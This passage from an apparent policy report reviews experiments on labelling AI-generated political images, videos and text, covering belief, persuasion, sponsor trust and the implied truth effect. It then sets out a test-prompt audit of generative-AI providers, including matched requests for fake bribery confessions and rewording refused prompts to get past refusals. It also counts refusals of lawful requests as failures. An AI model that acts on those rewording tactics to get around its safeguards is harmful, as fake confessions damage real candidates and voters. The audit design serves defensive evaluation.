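A provider could copy this design by opening the confession video with a few seconds of plain text. However, an editor can remove an opening card with one cut, and people who see only an excerpt will miss it. Text that stays on screen throughout is more likely to survive editing and excerpting, but viewers can ignore it more easily. Using both is sensible for a realistic fake of a real person, though none of these experiments compared an opening card with continuous text.

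### Knowing that the item is synthetic

Viewers who read a warning don't always accept it. When Clark and Lewandowsky gave participants a specific warning before showing them a deepfake, 69% in the first experiment and 82% in the second agreed that the video was a deepfake.

Those two experiments used a face swap. The third used a video made entirely with generative AI, which is closer to what a provider's model produces. The video showed a fictional vegan influencer admitting to having been seen eating meat. Of the 50 people who saw both the warning and the deepfake, only 60% agreed that the video was fake. The better technology may explain the lower figure, but the story was also different and the participants were British instead of American.

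The viewers' reasons are a bad sign for labels. Of the 30 people in the third experiment who accepted that the video was fake, only six mentioned the warning, while 24 pointed to something in the video itself, such as visual defects. As generators improve, viewers will see fewer defects, and a label will have to persuade people by itself, including those who prefer to trust their own eyes. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether viewers trust a warning more when it comes from a fact-checker, a government or the video's creator.

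A label's wording affects how viewers think a video was made. Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and that what it shows never happened. Florida's says that it was "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". When Brennen's team asked which technology had produced the ads, people who saw Michigan's label, or no label, generally chose technologies such as video editing. They didn't assume that AI was involved unless the label mentioned it. New York's label, which says "has been manipulated", may also leave viewers thinking of video editing rather than AI.

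In a study of still images by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants rated a label that mentioned AI as much more helpful for understanding how the picture was made than one that only warned it could mislead. A provider that wants viewers to know an item is AI-made should therefore use the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the label.

In the study of labelled Joe Biden videos that Fraunhofer AISEC summarises, participants were very good at recalling which statements came from deepfakes, and Republicans and people with a low opinion of Biden did better than others. Adena and colleagues found poor recall, but their task was different. The Biden videos were the main thing participants had to judge, while the news picture only accompanied an article. The confession video resembles the Biden videos because the clip itself carries the message. The crowd is more like the news picture,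 so voters may forget that it was generated even if they saw the label.

### Believing the claim

A viewer can still get the facts wrong after learning how an item was made. Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one real social media post containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several. Participants then did an unrelated task to take their minds off the post before rating how much they believed its claim.

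The first experiment, with 3,223 people, used labels adapted from existing policies and platforms. The second, with 4,356 people, systematically combined process labels, such as "generated using artificial intelligence", with harm labels, which warned that the image "could mislead people".

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The two approximate figures are calculated from the reported averages and interactions.

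| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| First | False | −0.23 |
| First | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| Second | AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| Second | Misleading | about −0.21 |
| Second | AI-generated and misleading | −0.34 |

Every label reduced belief, but not by much. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations moves a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. The combined label's drop of 0.34 moves the same viewer to about the 37th.

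In the first experiment, the label "manipulated" lowered belief significantly more than "AI-generated". In the second, adding a warning to "AI-generated" appeared to lower belief by roughly another tenth of a standard deviation. The combined effect of the two kinds of wording was no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and may have been slightly smaller.

For the confession video, this favours wording that covers both how the clip was made and that the event didn't happen. Vermont's required statement that the event didn't happen is more specific than "could mislead people" and may work better, but Wittenberg and colleagues didn't test it. A provider can truthfully put "AI-generated" on everything its model makes, but it can add that the event never happened only if it knows this, and it usually has to rely on the user's answer. A harm label on the candidate's own speech in Spanish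 would itself be misleading.

Process labels also reduce belief in ordinary text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults a mock BBC article about universal basic income. Half saw a version that ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. This estimate should represent the British public well because the researchers sampled adults at random instead of recruiting volunteers from an online marketplace.

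The label reduced belief less among the half of participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI. Going by the reported figures, belief fell by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. They ran the study in mid-2024, when many participants had heard little about generative AI. If they are right, a bare process label may reduce belief less now that people are more familiar with the technology. That would help honest sponsors, but it would also help those who rely on a bare "AI-generated" label to excuse a fake.

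Warnings had bigger effects in the video experiments, but also bigger failures. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 87.5% of viewers who got no warning relied on the deepfake in concluding that the influencer had eaten meat, compared with 56% of those who got a specific warning. Half of the 30 viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. The bribe experiments had a similar result, though they used different technology and involved a much more serious offence.

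Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, repeated the test with far more people. In each of their two experiments, 1,250 UK participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning described the video as a likely deepfake and its content as "likely to be false". It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the video with the warning still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video did.

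In the same data, the warning had a stronger effect on whether people thought the video was fake than on whether they thought the politician was guilty. In the first experiment, after allowing for the witness's accent, the warning accounted for 27% of the variation in how fake people thought the video was, but only 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was. The corresponding figures in the second experiment were 18% and 6%.

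One explanation is that people want a complete story. If they learn that the accusation is fake but nobody names another driver, they may keep blaming the only suspect they have. A provider can't complete the story because it doesn't know what happened, but a fact-checker or the accused politician might be able to.

In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also tried discrediting the supposed witness. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered belief in the accusation but didn't make the warning more effective. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the video's effect. A provider probably shouldn't discredit the person shown in a deepfake anyway, because that person is often its victim.

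A label's wording can be too general as well as too weak. Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a warning that only mentioned the existence of deepfakes. It didn't convince people that the video they watched was fake, but it lowered their average rating of the official's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did. The generic warning seems to have worked by making people more doubtful in general, so the researchers advise against it. A label should therefore refer to the particular item. "Some content in this ad may be AI-generated" is a poor choice when the provider knows which scene its model made.

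### Changing opinions and reputations

Labels have had less effect on opinions than on perceived accuracy. In the universal basic income study, the label slightly reduced readers' interest in learning more about the policy but did not measurably change their support for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy depends on more settled political views, which one article is unlikely to change.

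Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion more directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued for one of four fairly obscure policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

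On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). This interval rules out a large effect, but the label could still have removed up to about 18% of the persuasion. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Unlike in the British study, the label had no significant effect on how accurate readers thought the messages were.

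One weakness of the experiment is that the label described the AI as an expert, which no election law requires. This may have reassured readers who would otherwise have trusted the message less. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label credited them to AI instead of a human. In another, disclosure made little difference when the message matched the reader's personality, so labels may do little to protect voters from personalised campaign ads.

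The findings of Gallegos and colleagues also don't apply easily to the confession video. A good argument for paying athletes is still good if a machine produced it, but a recording of a confession is evidence only if the person really confessed. Viewers therefore have a much stronger reason to change their minds when they learn that the recording is fake. The study is more relevant to the Spanish speech, because a voter who learns that the voice is synthetic may still reasonably find the candidate's argument convincing.

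For a fake about a real person, reputation is probably the more important measure. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, people who had read the warning rated the official's unsuitability for a public position at 1.45 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.13 among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out. The difference shows that the deepfake did considerable damage despite the warning. The experiment can't show how much damage the warning prevented, because no group saw the deepfake without one.

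Correcting the facts may not repair this damage. In the American and Dutch experiment covered in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe that the footage was real but did not restore the politicians' reputations. Media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, explains in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave a viewer with "negative emotions about them", even if the viewer recognises the ad as synthetic.

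A label reading "This did not happen" corrects a belief, but the viewer has still watched a lifelike candidate accept a bribe. To reduce the emotional effect, a provider may have to change the picture rather than only the label's wording, for example by drawing the scene as a cartoon.

### How a label affects the sponsor

Brennen's team found that labeling an attack ad significantly lowered viewers' ratings of the attacker's appeal and trustworthiness but did not change their ratings of the target, an effect the team had not predicted. Without a label, viewers rated the two about equally.

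The label therefore hurt the sponsor but didn't help the person attacked. There may have been little damage to undo, since the unlabelled ads left the two candidates level. Viewers also didn't know the candidates, so they had no earlier opinion to return to. Even so, a provider shouldn't assume that a label that harms the sponsor also protects the person attacked.

Viewers lowered their ratings of candidates from their own party and of candidates with no party, but not necessarily of candidates from the other party. Brennen's explanation is that viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that those ratings had little room to fall. The lower ratings could still matter in a real campaign, because a candidate depends on supporters to donate and turn out.

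The two state wordings also had clearly different effects. Brennen thinks the word "manipulated" is part of the reason, because it "communicates a lot". But the labels differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of that word or show how Florida's label would have performed with an added sentence about conduct that didn't occur.

Other research suggests that the penalty isn't limited to attack ads. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. If that applies to campaigns, a sponsor can't avoid the penalty by explaining that the law or the provider required the label.

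Supporters of disclosure don't necessarily see lower trust as a problem. *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that viewers trust a labelled political ad less because the manipulation is misleading, so the drop in trust is a sign that "the disclosure is working". This is a good argument in the case of the confession video, because its sponsor deserves to lose trust.

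This answer is weaker for the Spanish speech, where the candidate has misled nobody about her views. It also doesn't fit the consultants' study. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, viewers became more distrustful even when the ad contained no AI-generated content, so some of the penalty must have come from the label itself. The consultants have an interest in this finding because they would prefer fewer mandatory labels, but their result is consistent with Brennen's.

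A provider can try to keep viewers' negative reaction to a label in proportion to how AI was used by describing what AI did. Voters learn much more from "AI translation of the candidate's own speech, in a copy of her voice" than from "AI-generated". Some indirect support comes from research by Li and Lu, as described by LeeYouk. Readers responded better to generated news images when the label gave protecting someone's privacy as the reason for using AI than when it gave cost or no reason. The generated images still reduced trust compared with photographs.

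Another study that LeeYouk summarises found that detailed disclosures on news articles led readers to check sources more often but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers preferred the detail. In LeeYouk's own test, 15 viewers examined posts whose creators had listed the AI techniques they used and sometimes the parts of the image they had altered. The viewers said they were more aware of partial AI edits, but approving of a disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust the picture. With so few people, the test is more useful for design ideas than for measuring effects. One way to apply its approach would be a notice that names the altered part of an image, such as "crowd generated with AI".

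### Sharing and voting

Labels that reduce belief don't necessarily reduce sharing. In the experiments on misleading images, the plain "AI-generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post (−0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second). People also said they were about as likely to like the post, comment on it or look for more information with the label as without it.

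Wording that suggested a problem worked better, at least in the first experiment, where "manipulated", "false" and "artificial" all reduced intended sharing. The effects were smaller in the second experiment, and many were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A provider that hopes to slow the spread of the confession video therefore has weak evidence that a harm label would help, and almost none that a process label would.

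These three labels also made people less interested in finding out more, which is a drawback if the subject is a serious accusation. A voter who sees "manipulated" and moves on is less likely to share the fake, but also less likely to find out whether the rival has a real corruption case. A provider could recommend that the sponsor link to its evidence beside the label, although none of these studies tested that.

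The result was different for headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), a study of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, found that the label reduced willingness to share as well as perceived accuracy. People may care more about accuracy when they share a headline than when they share a striking picture, which can be entertaining even if it is fake. If so, the picture result is the better guide to political memes.

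All of these sharing results depend on what people said they would do. Adena and colleagues measured demand for the news outlet's newsletter, which is closer to a real decision but still very different from voting. On average, demand changed little across the different pictures and labels.

None of these experiments measured votes. Brennen notes that political ads have little influence on which candidate people choose, but more on fundraising and turnout. Any effect of a label on an election result will therefore probably be small and very hard to detect.

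The date of publication may matter more than the label's wording. In the experiment PsyPost reports, viewers' negative feelings about the politicians had largely faded by the end of the week. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a fake confession released in June would do little lasting damage unless the campaign kept showing it, but people who saw one two days before the election would vote while the feeling was fresh. A provider could ask when the clip will run, and require a stronger label or refuse the request if the date falls in the last week before the election.

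### Results that may not carry over to video or voice

Most participants in the studies saw text or still images, but most of the concern is about realistic video and cloned voices.

| Study | Medium | Participants | What the label or warning changed | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | 4,976 | Perceived accuracy, intended sharing | |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Short policy messages | 1,601 | | Persuasion, perceived accuracy, intended sharing |
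| Wang and colleagues | News article with a picture | 3,861 | Perceived accuracy, interest | Policy support |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Still images in posts | 7,579 | Belief | Intended sharing, for "AI-generated" alone |
| NYU study, from Marketplace | Campaign ads | About 1,000 | Rating of the sponsor | Rating of the person attacked |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Deepfake confessions | 673 | Belief in guilt, in part | |
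| Spearing and colleagues | Deepfake accusation | 2,500 | Belief that the video was fake; belief in guilt, in part | |

Labels could have a larger or smaller effect on video than on text. A viewer has to take in a label while someone is talking, whereas a reader can stop and reread it. But a fake confession gives people a false belief they would not otherwise have had, so an effective warning has more to remove. The video experiments found large reductions in belief, but they used warnings that were very hard to miss, so they can't show what a line of small type would do.

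The main figures in the video experiments were also invented. Spearing and colleagues think a warning may work better when a deepfake contradicts what people already know about a famous person. If so, labels would protect a senator better than a first-time candidate for county commission.

None of these experiments tested a voice recording on its own, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for the Spanish speech. A spoken notice doesn't have to compete with a picture, but a listener who joins late will miss an opening notice and one who hangs up early will miss a closing one. Louisiana requires the disclosure at the start of an automated call, which at least matches the position of the warnings in the video experiments. A voice-cloning provider could test placement by playing listeners the same message with the notice at the start, at the end or in both places, then asking whether they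 had heard a real person.

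## What labels do to unlabelled and truthful media

A voter who sees an "AI-generated" label on one campaign video may start to assume that videos without labels are real. This is a version of the implied truth effect, the tendency to trust unlabelled items more because other items carry labels. Labels can also make voters too suspicious of truthful labelled items and of genuine unlabelled footage.

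### Fact-check warnings and the headlines without them

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues first documented the effect with fact-check warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In mid-2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half true and half false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the tag Facebook was using at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines.

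When some false headlines carried a warning tag, their average accuracy rating was 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for false headlines when no warnings were used. But the tags also raised the ratings of untagged false headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines, from 0.530 to 0.542. These increases were small, though about a third as large as the warning's effect on tagged headlines, and they did not differ significantly between Clinton and Trump supporters.

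The second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, said whether they would consider sharing each headline. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
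| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |

Pennycook and colleagues explain the result with a model of rational belief. A headline without a warning may be unchecked, or a fact-checker may have approved it. A reader who can't tell which should trust it slightly more than before. "TRUE" stamps remove the ambiguity, because an approved headline would carry one. Among participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% of those who saw both stamps.

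Pennycook and colleagues warn that if fewer than a third of false headlines get a tag, the tags could increase belief in false news overall. The threshold depends on the experiment. If tags raise belief in each untagged false headline by a third as much as they lower belief in each tagged one, the two effects cancel out when a quarter of false headlines carry a tag. Based on the sharing figures for false headlines in the second experiment, the threshold is about 32%.

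A "FALSE" warning is a verdict on a claim, so a reader can reasonably take its absence as weak evidence that the claim is true. An "AI-generated" label only describes how an item was made, so its absence is at most some evidence that a person or a camera made it. Voters who conclude from this that the item is true are making a mistake, because genuine footage can still mislead, as James Talarico's critics showed when they quoted half of his remark about the border.

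### Tests with AI labels

People do seem to make that mistake. In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people from the United States and the EU whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025). The posts paired human-made or AI-made images with true or false claims, six for each combination. One group saw no labels, and a second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For a third group, one in three images was mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one.

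Labels slightly helped participants reject false claims that came with AI images. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the groups that saw labels were about three percentage points less likely than the unlabelled group to reject false claims with human-made images, and about five points less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Both differences are estimates calculated from the study's odds ratios. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

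Participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating a labelled post as false and an unlabelled one as true, even when some of the labels were wrong. The researchers had hoped that labels might make people think harder about every post. Because of this shortcut, a sponsor with a real but misleading clip could benefit from the labels on other people's ads, much as the R Street Institute feared.

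*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images carried labels, participants thought the unlabelled content was more authentic.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with headlines. In both of their studies, AI labels had no statistically significant effect on how people rated unlabelled headlines. In the first study, even "false" labels did not significantly change the ratings of unlabelled true headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misinformation in text and in pictures may affect people differently.

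The second headline study found no clear effect on unlabelled headlines, but it was too small to distinguish an effect of the expected size from no effect. The AI label lowered ratings of labelled headlines by 0.11 points on a six-point scale. If the side effect were a third of that, as with the fact-check warnings, unlabelled headlines would gain about 0.04 points. The study's estimate was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11.

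The evidence for a spillover is fairly good for still images but unclear for headlines. None of these experiments tested video or cloned voices.

### How much trust an unlabelled item deserves

Some extra trust in unlabelled items is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let *p* be the share of items that AI made and *c* the share of those that carry a label. If genuine items never carry one, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is:

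$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{no label})=\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

We assume that AI made 20% of the items in a voter's feed and compare two labelling rates for those items. The first is 31%, the proportion of AI ads with a disclaimer in the Wesleyan count for September, and the second is a much better rate of 90%.

| AI items with a label | Unlabelled AI items per 1,000 | All unlabelled items per 1,000 | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made |
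|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 31% | 138 | 938 | 14.7% |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |

Without any labels, the voter should be 80% confident that an item is not AI-made. If 31% of AI-made items are labelled, she should be about 85% confident that an unlabelled item is not AI-made, so a modest rise in trust is rational. She goes wrong if she assumes that all AI-made items are labelled, because she would then have no doubts about the unlabelled items, although about one in seven of them is AI-made.

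Better label coverage makes each remaining unlabelled fake more credible. At 90% coverage, even a well-informed voter should be almost 98% confident that an unlabelled item isn't AI-made, and she will be wrong about the 20 unlabelled items that are. Better coverage still greatly reduces the number of mistakes. If voters accepted unlabelled items as genuine at rates matching these odds, they would be wrong about roughly 118 AI items per 1,000 at 31% coverage, but only about 20 at 90%.

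The calculation is too favourable to labels because it assumes they go missing at random. People who plan to deceive voters have the most reason to leave a label off or crop it out. Suppose that 50 of the 200 AI items are meant to deceive, and that only five of those carry a label while the overall rate stays at 31%. Deceptive AI items would then make up 45 of the 938 unlabelled items, or 4.8%, compared with 5% if nothing had a label. A missing label would give the voter some evidence of whether AI made the item, but almost none of whether someone was using AI to deceive her.

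Viewers may not consciously assume that every AI image is labelled. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% told Höltervennhoff and colleagues that they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but people seem able to distrust a labelling system and still be influenced by it.

### Labels on truthful and lightly edited items

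Overlabelling means labelling items that don't require disclosure or don't mislead anyone, such as a real photograph with a minor AI edit. Meta had this problem in 2024, when it labelled edited photographs "Made with AI". Users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures, and Meta quickly changed the label to "AI Info".

An AI label can reduce belief in something true. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. The drop was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label, so readers evidently didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

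The second headline study shows why. People appear to assume that "AI-generated" means full automation unless told otherwise. The label had a significant effect on participants who got no explanation of it and on those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. It had no significant effect on those who read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources.

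This suggests that Meta's vaguer wording did not solve the problem. Altay and Gilardi expect readers to take labels such as "AI info" to mean that AI did all the work. This is another reason to describe what AI did in the cloned Spanish speech, although the evidence comes from headlines, not voices.

The penalty also applies to pictures. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels on AI images reduced people's belief in political posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels lowered the credibility of correct science posts and raised that of false ones. The result for false posts conflicts with the much larger studies of misleading images, so a provider shouldn't base a policy on it.

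The penalty may also depend on what else people think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI wrote a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Election feeds also mix AI and human content, so the penalty may apply there.

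Labels may lead honest creators to hide small edits. LeeYouk interviewed a creator who used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and did not disclose it. The creator worried that viewers would see a label, assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. LeeYouk spoke to only two creators at this stage, so the interviews can't show how common this is. A campaign designer who uses AI to extend the sky behind a candidate would have the same reason not to disclose it.

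Frequent labels could also cause label fatigue, where people stop noticing or caring about them. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels become less effective with repeated exposure, but did not test this themselves. In the Höltervennhoff study, people saw 12 labels in about ten minutes, and the labels still affected their judgements on average, which is some evidence against immediate fatigue. However, the task was to spot false claims, so participants had more reason to look at the labels than someone scrolling through a feed for weeks before an election.

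### Doubt about genuine footage

General warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt real videos. In 2022, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow published two survey experiments on informing voters about deepfakes. According to Altay and Gilardi's summary, people who had learned about deepfakes were more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two other studies in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of videos whether or not they were deepfakes.

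Labels on particular items don't seem to spread doubt as widely. Altay and Gilardi found that participants had about the same trust in news and journalists whether or not they saw AI labels. Wang and colleagues found that a label on one article did not increase readers' general concern about online misinformation. This is another reason to prefer a specific label to a general warning.

In the British news experiment by Adena and colleagues, many participants thought a real news agency photograph was synthetic. Believing a picture was AI-made reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels did little to correct these mistaken beliefs.

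Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at a Michigan airport.

In principle, wider labelling makes this excuse less plausible. If one in seven unlabelled clips is made by AI, a politician filmed taking a real bribe can reasonably hope voters will believe the clip is one of them. If 90% of AI clips are labelled, only about one in 41 unlabelled clips is made by AI. But wrongly labelling the genuine recording as AI would help the politician more than any denial. Survey participants worried more about missing labels than about wrong ones. Asked which was worse, 34% chose unlabelled AI images and 17% chose real images wrongly labelled as AI, while 48% thought both were equally bad.

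Labels for genuine footage could help with both problems. YouTube now displays "Captured with a camera" when a video's provenance metadata supports it, a label similar to the "TRUE" stamps that eliminated the implied truth effect for headlines. But those stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines without a stamp. If voters learned to expect a camera label, a volunteer with an old phone might struggle to convince them that her footage was real.

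### How the provider's options compare

No published experiment appears to have compared how refusal and different labelling policies affect these two harms. The table combines the results above with some inference.

| Policy | Extra trust in unlabelled fakes | Lost trust in truthful media | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse realistic fakes | Probably little, because viewers see no labels | Probably little, though a broad ban also stops some truthful items | Inferred |
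| Put an invisible mark on everything | Little, until platforms turn the marks into labels | Little, until platforms turn the marks into labels | Inferred |
| Put a visible label on everything | Some | Some, with a risk of label fatigue | Both harms measured for images, and the second for headlines; fatigue over a campaign inferred |
| Put a visible label on political items only | Some, especially for political fakes that the provider misses | Less for everyday pictures, but truthful political items still lose trust | Both harms measured for images in political posts; the comparison with labelling everything inferred |

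If one provider labels everything it generates but others don't, voters still see a partly labelled feed. Invisible marks lead to a similar result once platforms read them, because platforms labelled only 61% of the test uploads in September. Refusal adds no labels, but voters who hear that the big AI companies won't fake a candidate may trust realistic clips from other tools more, although nobody seems to have tested this.

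If a provider labels only political items, fakes made by users who hide their political purpose go unlabelled. These fakes could benefit most from the implied truth effect if voters expect a label on every political fake. The provider can reduce this risk by labelling any realistic scene of a recognisable person, whatever purpose the user states. This rule would still miss fakes that show no recognisable person, such as a scene of a cheering crowd.

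In one of Clark and Lewandowsky's bribe experiments, a prominent warning reduced the share of viewers who relied on the fake confession by 39 percentage points. The side effects in the Höltervennhoff study were only about three to five points. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is large enough to justify a visible label on a confession video that the provider has agreed to make. On an ordinary AI image, the label's benefit was also only about three points, so the side effects could cancel it out. A generated handshake behind a slogan misleads nobody, so a visible label would have the same side effects with almost no benefit, and an invisible mark is the better choice.

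## How a provider's compliance could be checked

A provider may promise that its system refuses certain requests, marks the files it makes, reminds users about disclosure and treats political parties alike. Outsiders can test each promise, but they need more than published advertisements to do so.

Suppose the confession video runs on television with no label and no detectable mark. The provider may have delivered the file unmarked, an editor may have cropped out the label and damaged the watermark, or the campaign may have used an open-weight model that adds no mark. The ad would look the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether the provider or the sponsor is at fault.

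Published ads also leave out the requests a system refused, so measuring its failure rate requires knowing how many requests it received. Suppose provider A receives 1,000 requests for fake confessions and wrongly fulfills ten, while provider B receives ten and fulfills them all. If campaigns publish all 20 videos, the two providers look equally careless, even though A's failure rate is 1% and B's is 100%.

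### A test-prompt audit, step by step

In a test-prompt audit, outsiders send a fixed set of requests to a model and score the responses. The Tow Center and NewsGuard ran small ones in October 2025. A fuller audit would start from the provider's published rules. The auditor would copy each rule, note its date and use it to predict how the model will respond. For example, the auditor would predict from OpenAI's rule on likenesses that ChatGPT won't make a photorealistic picture of a political rival taking a bribe.

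Some rules, such as OpenAI's ban on campaign messaging "at scale", are harder to test because a single request can't show whether the provider enforces them. The auditor could ask for 200 versions of one ad, each for a different group of voters, and record whether and when the system stops. If a rule is too vague for the auditor to predict any result, the auditor should report that instead of inventing a threshold.

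The auditor then writes matched prompts, which are identical except for one feature.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Request and medium | Fake confession (picture, audio, video); own candidate's cloned voice (audio); cheering crowd (picture, video); burglar cartoon (picture, video); realistic but absurd scene (picture, video) |
| Candidate's party | Democratic, Republican |
| Office | US senator, state legislator, county commissioner |
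| Language | English, Spanish |
| Stated purpose | None, election ad |

The first row has ten combinations, so the whole grid has 10 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompts. Four wordings of each make 960, of which 288 are requests for a fake confession. The absurd scene, which could resemble Bruce Blakeman's park video, tests whether the system can handle satire that looks real.

If the Democratic senator is much more famous than the Republican one, a difference in refusals might reflect fame rather than party. The auditor should use several pairs of politicians who are about equally well known. A consenting volunteer can stand in for the county commissioner, so the auditor can upload the same photograph each time and change only the party in the prompt. Using a volunteer also avoids making a damaging fake of a real local candidate.

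Many requests for political media are lawful, so the auditor has to count a wrongful refusal as a failure. Otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. The auditor should report wrongful refusals separately from prohibited items the system produced, because a single average could hide a serious problem with either.

Auditors should send the same prompts through both the provider's app and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model, because the two can behave differently. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) found that products built on another company's model often lacked the marks that the model's developer used in its own product. Auditors should also test free and paid accounts, since some companies remove visible labels for paying customers.

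Image and video models involve some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. The auditor should repeat at least some prompts on different days and record the model version. The auditor should also decide in advance how many rewordings to allow. NewsGuard's success rate with Sora rose sharply when its analysts rephrased refused requests, so a fair report gives the rate both with and without rewording.

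Each result is then scored against the provider's own rules:

| Promise | What the auditor sends or checks | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses prohibited requests | Requests that the rules ban | The system makes the item |
| Allows everything else | Lawful requests that the rules permit | The system refuses, or returns something that doesn't do the job |
| Marks its output | Every file the system delivers | The promised label or mark is missing or unreadable |
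| Informs users | Requests that mention an election ad | The promised reminder is missing or wrong |
| Treats parties alike | Matched pairs | The system refuses, labels or warns one party's side more often |

Two people should score each result separately. The auditor can first black out names and parties in refusals and reminders, although the scorers will still recognise a senator in a picture.

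Finally, the auditor publishes the results. It should publish the scoring rules before testing begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome. It should also keep some prompts secret for the next round, because a provider could otherwise tune its filters to the test. Rijsbosch and colleagues put their images and detection software online for others to check. That was reasonable for pictures of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, but an auditor shouldn't release dozens of realistic fake bribery confessions just before an election.

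### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose a system correctly refuses all of 300 requests for a prohibited confession. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

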